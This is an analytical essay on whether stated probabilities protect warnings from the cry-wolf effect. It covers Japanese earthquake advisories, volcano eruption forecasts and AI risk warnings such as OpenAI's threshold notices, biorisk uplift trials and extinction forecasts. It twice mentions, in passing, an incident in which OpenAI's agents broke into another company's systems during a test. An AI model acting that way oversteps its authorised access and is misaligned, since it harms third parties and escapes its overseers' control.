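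People's stated intentions are the closest we have to a measure of the cry-wolf effect. In 2023 and 2024, the researchers asked what people would do if a future advisory came with a stated probability, from 80% down to 0.1%. At every probability, fewer people in 2024 than in 2023 said they would buy supplies, secure furniture, sleep in a safer room or take most of the other steps. This looks like a weaker response to the same probability after a non-event. But more people said they would check their emergency bags, and the share who would do nothing fell by nearly ten percentage points when the stated probability was low. Many people may have learned how to respond sensibly to a small risk, since checking the bag was one of the steps the government had recommended.

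People did little in August. About a quarter did nothing, 27% checked their stocks of food or fuel, and only about 5% secured furniture or moved to a safer place to sleep. Over half said that their sense of danger had gone within three days, or had never risen, although the advisory lasted a week. That decline came before anyone could call the advisory a false alarm, so it could be warning fatigue but not a cry-wolf effect. Ohtani and Hayashi also compare these actions with the much higher shares who had said in 2023 that they would act on an 80% chance. The comparison is unfair because nobody had told people in August that the chance was 80%.

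The share of households storing water had risen from 53% in 2023 to 65%, and the share storing food from 42% to 52%. The advisory may have contributed, but so may the Noto earthquake of January 2024.

More than 60% of the municipalities at risk also said they had been confused about how to respond, according to a Cabinet Office survey reported by The Japan Times (2024) in November. Hashimoto, a critic of the system, told the newspaper that regular advisories at such low odds could breed complacency, and that people should always be ready for a great earthquake. His worry is reasonable, but one advisory in seven years is too few to test it.

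A second advisory came on 9 December 2025, under a separate system for the coast off Hokkaido and Sanriku in the north. In *Survey and Analysis of Corporate and Organizational Responses*, Suzuki, Mizui and colleagues describe a questionnaire sent to 65 companies and organisations between February and April 2026 about what they had done after the advisory and whether their response had gone smoothly. Their summary lists the questions but not the answers, and none of the questions on the northern advisory covers trust in it or the stated odds. Another question is whether organisations' view of the Nankai Trough risk has changed since 2024, and the answers could show whether the earlier response has faded.

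Everyone in Japan received the same announcement, so researchers can't separate the effect of the number from everything else. The 2024 surveys are still useful evidence that a probability can be official, accurate and widely reported without people believing it.

### False alarms and missed eruptions at volcanoes

The problem is harder for volcanologists, because their forecasts are poor and a missed eruption can kill dozens of people. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) calculated what a machine-learning forecast would have saved at five volcanoes. The model uses four days of seismic data to produce a score between 0 and 1 for the next 48 hours, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold.

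They measure the value of a threshold by comparing the cost of following the forecast with the cost of never acting:

value = 1 − (C × b + L × m) / L

Here C is the cost of a false alarm, b is the number of false alarms, L is the loss from missed eruptions and m is the share of eruptions missed. A perfect forecast would score 1, and a forecast worse than none would score below 0.

For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, Ardid and colleagues assumed that a false alarm cost $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five caused a $20 million disaster. On average, a missed eruption would cost as much as eight false alarms. An alert threshold of 0.6 would have cut total costs by 36%. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, a threshold of 0.8 would have caught the eruption and cut losses by 90%, but would also have produced 40 false alarms. They conclude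 that forecasters should prioritize reducing misses, and should accept more alarms if they can keep the public's trust.

The cry-wolf effect bears on that condition, but the calculation ignores it. The calculation assumes that people act on every alarm and that acting removes all danger to life. The researchers discuss public response at length but did not measure it.

| Claim about public response | Basis |
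|---|---|
| Repeated false alarms weaken compliance | Earlier research, which they acknowledge is mixed |
| Compliance falls most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing | Their own argument |
| Openness about uncertainty can preserve credibility | Earlier research on risk communication |
| People keep evacuating for tsunami warnings despite many false alarms | Their own statement, with no figures |
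| People would accept alerts more readily as signs of raised risk | Analogy with fire-danger ratings |

Their case for precaution could hold even if many people ignored the alarms, at least at Ontake. The model missed no eruptions there, so the remaining 10% of the cost came from false alarms. If enough people had ignored the last alarm that only half of the avoidable loss was prevented, the saving would still have been at least 40%. The authorities could also close the mountain's trails. The forecast would then depend less on hikers' trust than on the patience of officials and local businesses. At Whakaari, tour operators would have borne much of the cost of closures, and Ardid and colleagues expect such businesses to lobby against them.

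Officials at these volcanoes could not protect trust by publishing the model's score as a percentage. Ardid and colleagues call the score a "likelihood proxy", and it does not behave like a calibrated probability. Every Ontake alarm required a score of at least 0.8, but only about one in 41 was followed by the eruption. People who had heard "80%" each time would have had good reason to distrust the source after two or three failures. At Whakaari, the best threshold stayed between 0.85 and 0.90 over a wide range of assumed costs, whereas with calibrated probabilities it would move with the cost-loss ratio. Someone would first have to convert the scores into calibrated probabilities, which at Ontake would probably be a few percent.

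The researchers also reduced the burden of alarms in a simpler way, by keeping an alert in force until the score had stayed below the threshold for several days. A score that kept crossing the threshold then produced one long alert instead of many short ones. At Whakaari between 2015 and 2020, with a threshold of 0.7, this put the volcano under alert on 118 of 1,645 days and still gave warning before the fatal eruption. Nobody also measured whether the public would find one long alert less tiresome than several short ones.

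### The missing field trial

No field trial seems to have compared a stated probability with a plain alert after false alarms. Ripberger and colleagues describe none in their 2020 report, Mylne's account of the Met Office's own research includes none, and the Japanese surveys had no group that received a plain alert about the same danger. A trial would not be hard to design. The developers of the fire-warning app that von der Linde and colleagues tested could show a random half of users the chance of a fire with each alert. The app would need calibrated probabilities and enough users to detect a difference in how fast trust falls. If the effect is as small as the laboratory results suggest, that would take far more people than the original experiments had.

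## How AI warnings are worded and what happened after them

AI has no equivalent of a weather service to issue official warnings. Warnings come from the companies that build it, their current and former staff, academics and campaigners, who all choose their own wording. Some are threshold notices, in which a developer announces that a model has reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires extra safeguards. Others are numerical forecasts, such as a 30% chance of some event by 2027. Many are public statements with no number.

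Anyone can score a forecast that has a number, a date and a clearly defined event. Few AI warnings have all of these, so people can argue for years about whether one was a false alarm.

### A threshold notice without a probability

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry, which in its policy means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was applying the classification as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could add up to crossing it.

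In tests, the agent answered four of ten very hard biology questions correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the previous model, but it did no better than earlier models at working out why virology experiments had failed. Seven outside experts thought it could help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI gave no probability that the agent had crossed the threshold.

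The notice worked like a binary alert with a low threshold, since it switched on a set of safeguards. That can be the right policy even when the danger is unlikely, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But news reports differed on how sure the company was. Fortune (2025) wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) said that the model might raise the risk. Transformer quoted the company's caveat in full under the headline *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

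### Why the laboratory trial could not settle the matter

The closest thing to an outcome for this notice came in February 2026, when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reported a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

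Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people in either group finished to show that the July notice was a false alarm, even if it is read as saying that AI could now turn novices into virus-makers. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 30% of the time.

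The intermediate results were also more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

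A better trial would still not have shown whether OpenAI was right, because OpenAI never said how likely it thought the danger was. Suppose the trial's result is three times as likely if AI gives novices no meaningful help as if it does. A forecaster who had put the chance of meaningful help at 10% should then lower it to about 4%, one who had said 50% should lower it to 25%, and one who had said 90% should lower it to 75%. The first forecaster looks sensible and the third looks overconfident, but OpenAI's notice is compatible with all three.

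The threshold is also vague, since "meaningfully help" has no figure attached. A success rate 1.4 times as high might or might not count. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that controlled trials are hard to interpret unless researchers specify the threshold in advance. Their method, developed at Amazon, fixes who counts as a novice, what kind of attack is in scope and what improvement counts as material. When they tried it on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, they confirmed a material improvement only for radiological ones. A company that used such rules would at least make a claim that a trial could contradict.

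AI models also change faster than anyone can test them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks to see why AI had helped so little with a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that poor lab technique was the problem. But only 29 of the 56 had used the right pieces and the right method. Many of the rest had followed wrong advice from the models, which made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial is therefore weak evidence about newer models, even if its results hold for those of mid-2025.

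Each side can cite a study that supports its view. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the laboratory trial alongside another 2026 study, in which novices did tasks entirely at a computer and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Meanwhile the notice became routine, and OpenAI repeated it almost word for word for GPT-5. By August 2026 OpenAI was rating an update to ChatGPT's everyday models "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. An alert that stays on for more than a year is hard to call false, but it doesn't help people tell whether this month's model is more dangerous than last month's. If people stop noticing it, that would be warning fatigue rather than a cry-wolf effect, because nobody has shown that the notice was wrong.

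### A warning that its issuer confirmed

OpenAI's notices about GPT-6 Astra had a clearer outcome. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed Astra did meet it.

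The evidence was fairly specific. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. One attack took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. In another test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

In the usual terms this was a hit, confirmed 25 days after the first warning. However, the warning was about an ability, not an attack, and OpenAI both issued it and decided that it had come true. The software's maintainers can check the two flaws, but outsiders have to take much of the rest on trust.

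The notice could also have turned out to be a false alarm, since OpenAI kept testing Astra and then announced whether it had reached the threshold. In the meantime, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It also held back a large training run until 28 August, partly because of a separate incident in which its agents had broken into another company's systems. If the later tests had put Astra below the threshold, some of that delay would have looked unnecessary.

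The first notice is much harder to judge as a forecast. "Cannot rule out" fits a 5% chance and a 60% chance equally well, and it would have been true even if Astra had turned out harmless. Readers also cannot tell whether OpenAI became more confident between 7 and 18 August or only changed its phrasing. If the company had said 40%, then 60%, then 95%, readers would now have a small record to compare with its notices about later models.

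### Forecasts with a number and a date

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and no such system exists by then, his figures imply about a 43% chance of one in 2028 (30 points out of the remaining 70).

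A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no such system by the end of 2028, Clark's 60% will score 0.36, and a sceptic who said 10% will score 0.01. If there is one, Clark will score 0.16 and the sceptic 0.81. A single result would be weak evidence of how well either of them forecasts.

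Clark also wrote, in a passage that ForkLog quotes, that if the system has not appeared by the end of 2028, the current technology probably has some deficiency and progress will need human invention. Saying this in advance makes it harder for him to push the date back without explanation. The weak point is the definition of the event, because a company might have a system that does nearly all the work of building its successor while a few people still approve the plans. The company itself would probably be the main source of evidence on how much those people mattered.

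A warning that gives a date but no probability is easier to discredit than one that gives both. In June 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic considered AI that designs its own successors plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted that it would arrive by March 2028. The article adds that OpenAI treats it as a goal, so "predicted" may be too strong. If such AI hasn't arrived by April 2028, critics can say that OpenAI was wrong, but the period covered by Clark's 60% forecast won't end for another nine months.

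Forecasting sites have a different problem because their forecasts keep changing. Metaculus, where volunteers estimate the dates of future events, publishes running medians for the arrival of general AI. A median date is a numerical forecast, meaning that the typical forecaster puts the chance of arrival by then at about 50%. The median moves whenever people revise their estimates, so if it is 2029 now and 2029 passes without general AI, the site will by then show a later date. Its current forecast will never be overdue. Revising a forecast is good practice, and in Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiments it reduced trust in a source less than being wrong did. But to score the site, somebody has to keep the old medians, and people who see only the current one may suspect that the date is always pushed back.

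The best-known numbers concern human extinction and are much harder to score. The table lists some reported in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* and in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an October 2026 essay that defends the people giving the warnings.

| Forecaster | Stated chance | Event | When it could be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI wipes out humanity within a decade | 2036 |
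| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity | No date |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | Depends on when that happens |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone | No date |

Only Hubinger's forecast has a date, and a decade without the event would barely count against a chance of just over 10%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to give the forecaster credit, so every extinction forecast that people can check will have been followed by humanity's survival, however good the forecaster was.

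A commenter on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* pointed out that many people estimate extinction risks, that their estimates range from negligible to virtually certain, and that none of them claims the catastrophe is already happening. Listeners who treat these forecasters as one source will hold the most alarming estimate against all of them.

### Statements without a number

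The example sceptics cite most readily is the staged release of GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI announced that this language model was too risky to release in full, and it published smaller versions first. According to the Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (April 2026), OpenAI then released the model it had held back as too dangerous, "and nothing happened" except that people became more curious about the company.

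Whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm depends on what it had warned of. OpenAI delayed releasing the full model while it studied the risk of misuse, such as producing misleading text in bulk. It never predicted a catastrophe, but it didn't say how much misuse it expected or how likely that was, so critics could supply their own version of the claim. The same vagueness makes it impossible to refute defenders who say that the delay was sensible caution and that a quiet outcome proves nothing.

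A Straits Times column used the GPT-2 story to cast doubt on a warning from a different company. Anthropic had just restricted its Mythos model to a few approved firms because it could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The column calls that evidence unsettling but treats the announcement, like GPT-2's, as a case of using fear as a sales pitch. Readers who concluded that such dangers are imaginary would have been poorly prepared for September, when OpenAI reported similar abilities in Astra. A cry-wolf effect among AI developers would look like this, with one company's old warning reducing trust in another's new one, although a single column can't show how many people reacted that way.

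Other warnings without a stated probability do include dates. The same column reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in January 2026 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In February, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months, or by August 2027. Because both used a form of "could", neither statement can strictly turn out false, but few people will remember that if most accountants still have their jobs in 2028.

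### The argument over whether AI warners have cried wolf

AI safety advocates are now commonly accused of crying wolf. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said they had a crying wolf problem because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. In a forum debate the next month, the advocates' defenders replied that critics hardly ever cite a specific prediction that had a date attached and failed. One defender had publicly asked for examples and received none that clearly qualified, although most of the people who saw the request were probably sympathetic to the advocates.

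Some campaigners had called for strict rules on models that now look harmless. The public can easily mistake such calls for predictions of disaster. One defender took the rare step of setting a deadline, accepting that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years.

Commenters disagreed about whether hedging helps. Some wanted every warning to stress its uncertainty, so that warners would lose less credibility if nothing happened. Others thought that politicians don't act urgently on hedged messages, and were willing to lose some credibility later to get action now. One commenter put the chance of doom at about 90% and expected people to accuse him of crying wolf if humanity survived, but noted that one-in-ten outcomes aren't that uncommon.

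The argument intensified in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger then gave his figure of more than 10%. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) was unimpressed by "10%, 20%, maybe even 30%", writing, "We all love a nice round number." He listed years of warnings about lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, and concluded that "None of that has come to pass."

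Jones is wrong about the numbers, at least so far, because a forecast for the next ten years can't fail in its first month. He also wrote a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. That was a real loss of control, though a very small one compared with what the warners fear. He has a better case against statements that called enormous risks imminent, gave no date, and were repeated every year.

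Jones and Prospect both reported roughly the probability Hubinger had given, whereas OpenAI's careful wording about ChatGPT agent turned into "can provide meaningful assistance" within a day. But Jones still counted the warnings that gave probabilities as cries of wolf along with the rest, much as the villagers in the parable heard "5%" as "there's a wolf".

Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, thinks the extinction warnings are mistaken. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made it harder to deal with the harms AI already causes. He also defends Coxon against personal attacks, and thinks some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculation. His headline denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, whereas Coxon had said that it could.

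Most of the critics doubt the motives of the people giving the warnings more than their forecasting. Daily Sabah reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would hold back its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. Marcus said the companies' talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing", since both had just filed to go public. The investor Michael Burry called the slowdown proposals "self-serving", according to *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* in Tom's Guide.

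*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* answers these critics with evidence about who is giving the warnings. It cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, long before he had a company to promote. Coxon, Kokotajlo and others gave up or risked large sums to speak out.

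This is a good reply to the claim that the whole idea is a marketing ploy. It does less to show that any particular announcement had no commercial motive, and it has no bearing on whether the warnings are right, because sincere people can be badly calibrated. The marketing claim is also hard to test. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would not go public in 2026, Burry took the delay as further support for his view. If selling shares and not selling them both count as evidence of marketing, the claim is even harder to refute than a warning that gives a 5% chance of disaster.

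Giving a probability does little to answer doubts about the speaker's motives. The Straits Times column cites studies showing that people find an argument more persuasive when the speaker admits its weaknesses, and suggests that AI companies may be candid for that reason. Someone who thinks this way will see "we have no definitive evidence" or "about 10%" as part of the sales pitch. Prospect similarly says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", meaning the habit of letting the industry decide what the debate is about.

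### Whether the public has stopped listening

The public still seemed to respond to AI warnings in September 2026. Coxon and Hubinger, two little-known researchers, set off a political scramble even though, as Prospect notes, they said nothing new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book-length warning in 2014, and Stephen Hawking had repeated the message for years. The magazine suggests that the researchers' words may have had this effect because unease about AI had already been growing. That fits the field studies of tornadoes, in which most people didn't count false alarms and judged each warning partly by what they could see around them.

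However, heavy news coverage doesn't show that people trusted the warnings, and it would have missed those who had stopped listening. A poll that asked the same people every year whether they believe AI warnings and whether earlier ones came true would settle this, but nobody seems to have run one. Without it, both sides are guessing about the size of the cry-wolf effect.

The biggest test of these warnings might be a crash in AI investment, which few of them mention. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post by a critic of short timelines, predicts such a crash and argues that it could damage the reputation of effective altruism, a movement in which many of the extinction warnings took shape. A fall in share prices wouldn't refute a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036, but people who had heard warnings and sales pitches from the same companies might reasonably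 lose faith in both.

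## Whether stated probabilities would make AI warnings last longer

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gave people a warning about AI with or without a probability and then measured their trust after nothing happened. Two experiments come fairly close. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied the risk messages that people see when they ask a chatbot about their health. The messages varied in whether they were specific to health and whether they explained why chatbots make mistakes, but not in whether they gave a chance of error. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants repeatedly read an AI system's answer and its stated confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the result. This shows how people come to trust an AI's answers, which may differ from how they come to trust people who warn about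 AI.

The case for putting probabilities in AI warnings rests on evidence from weather, earthquakes and laboratory games. How well that evidence applies to AI depends on the kind of warning.

### Where AI warnings resemble the experiments

| Condition under which probabilities helped | Near-term capability forecasts | Threshold notices | Estimates of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated numbers | Checkable, with a mixed record | Rarely any number to check | Not checkable |
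| Many rounds and quick feedback | Results within months or a few years | A few notices a year, often with no clear result | No useful feedback |
| Known costs and losses | Known to some firms and officials | Partly known to the developer | Enormous loss, disputed cost |
| Advice alongside the number | Rare | Usual, in the form of safeguards | Common, but often drastic |
| Probabilities that are not tiny | Usually met | Usually met for the ability, not for the harm | Often not met for any one year |

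Bolton and Katok's game gave players favorable conditions. The probabilities were true, the prices were on the screen, and players saw the result immediately. Even when they had paid for protection, they saw whether the loss would have happened, so they always knew whether a forecast had been right.

Forecasts of near-term capability share this last feature, because precautions don't stop an AI from scoring well on a test, but warnings of harm usually lack it. If a company locks down a model that might help attackers and no attack follows, outsiders can't tell whether the precaution worked or the danger was imaginary. A commenter on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay about AI warnings, argues that people who heed a correct warning may prevent the disaster, and others will then accuse the warner of crying wolf. A company can avoid this problem by making a claim about what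 the model can do, which testers can check with the safeguards off.

The costs of acting on an AI forecast and the losses from ignoring it are less clear than they are for a weather forecast. Someone who hears that AI will probably be able to do a day's programming without help by 2030 has no obvious way to protect themselves. A firm deciding how many junior programmers to train knows roughly what a wrong guess would cost, so it could use the probability much as a road manager uses the chance of ice. For most of the public, a capability forecast could preserve trust without improving any decision.

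Adding good advice to a probability doesn't seem to weaken whatever protection the probability gives. In Bolton and Katok's game, the damage from each wrong forecast did not differ significantly between players who saw both and players who saw only the probability. But the advice in that game was always the best available, and following it cost at most 75 tokens. In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, students trusted accurate probabilities less when overcautious advice came with them. AI warnings often come with advice to halt development, and listeners who find that advice absurd may reject the probability as well.

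Very low probabilities are the hardest to use in warnings, because they may sound like "no" even when the risk is among the most serious. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an example. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering students who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and a separate study of how an attack would be carried out also gave significant results. It equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

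A government that heard only "0.6%" might do nothing, even if safeguards costing $1 billion would remove the extra risk. In LeClerc's experiment on extreme cold, students responded far more to a comparison with the usual odds than to a probability, so "six times the usual risk" might work better. Either way, the warning should include the expected deaths.

### How AI forecasts have turned out

A stated probability seems to help only if it is roughly right, as Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiments suggested. People who forecast AI progress have a short record, and their most common error on ability tests has been to underestimate how well AI systems would do.

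In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) how well the best AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

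The error is smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five problems. The best models had each solved one when the institute asked its question. The median expert expected about two, and the actual result was five. That is a clear underestimate, but a difference of three problems on one test can't show how badly calibrated the experts are in general.

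Other forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The true scores were far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast that by the end of the year an AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

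People who worry most about AI have done better at forecasting, at least over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the forecasts of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and its social media posts. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

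| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
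| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters weren't systematically alarmist about capability. Their one large overestimate was of how worried the public would be.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in three areas: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These forecasts are the closest thing to a scored set of threshold warnings. OpenAI raised all three levels. The forecasts' mean squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone on.

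Nobody could score the fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed the category from its policy during the year. The other three have a weakness too, since they recorded OpenAI's decisions about its own models, and OpenAI raised the biology level only as a precaution.

The forecasting record matters most for warnings in biology, where it contains errors in both directions. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts expected such abilities between 2030 and 2040. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks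 from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, could already match the virologists.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results of a randomised trial. Novices in the trial attempted the steps of making a virus in a real laboratory, some with AI and some with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks, but 7% did. Most forecasters were also surprised by how little AI helped.

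Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do on a test, and in the one careful trial they overestimated how much it would help a novice. A warning of harm depends on both, so the coding scores don't show that such warnings are too cautious, nor does one small trial show that they are exaggerated.

The forecasters who expected too little are also mostly different people from those who give the public warnings. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders say about imminent superintelligence. An error of three programming problems is little evidence that those leaders are right. But it suggests that a public body using the panel's medians would produce misses as well as false alarms. Listeners might then start adjusting its probabilities upward, as people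 who had seen many misses did in the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues.

Estimates of catastrophe can be checked only indirectly, through the forecasters' record on other questions. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions, some on human extinction and some on the next few years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions now have answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so their record so far gives listeners little help in deciding which group to believe about extinction.

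### What the dates refer to

A long record won't help if listeners and forecasters have different events in mind. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, while Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028. Most of the apparent conflict could come from the different definitions.

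The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The forecast date is when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying this by the conditional chance of about 50% by 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40%, which rises to 50% in the late 2050s.

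The same panel gives much earlier dates for narrower abilities. The median expert gives a 50% chance that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gives the same chance by 2028. An AI could do this and still fail at law, teaching and accountancy. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks how researchers' dates change, uses an intermediate definition of AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

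A definition of AGI can sound stricter than another and still be easier to meet. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, notes that the definition used on Metaculus requires progress in robotics but does not cover long projects or new scientific ideas. An AI could meet that definition and still be unable to do most jobs that people do from home.

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030, apparently including physical work. That is more demanding than the institute's AGI, yet they expected it 20 years earlier. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, they will have been wrong and should lose credibility, whatever probabilities or definitions they used, but the experts who said 2050 shouldn't be blamed for that error.

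### False precision, disagreement and shared assumptions

A figure such as 1.5% looks more exact than anyone's knowledge of bioterrorism, and critics may reasonably object that it presents a guess as a fact. Forecasters can show their uncertainty by giving a range. Dries and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that numerical ranges don't seem to affect how credible people find a source, and that people trust numerical statements of uncertainty more than verbal ones.

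Estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk may also be more reliable than estimates of the baseline risk. The two bioterrorism studies put the baseline at 0.1% and 0.3% a year, for somewhat different events, so it is uncertain by at least a factor of three. Their estimates of AI's effect are closer, at a sixfold increase in one study and a fivefold increase in the other. This is mild evidence that the multiple is more reliable, though both studies rely on expert judgement about a kind of attack with almost no precedents.

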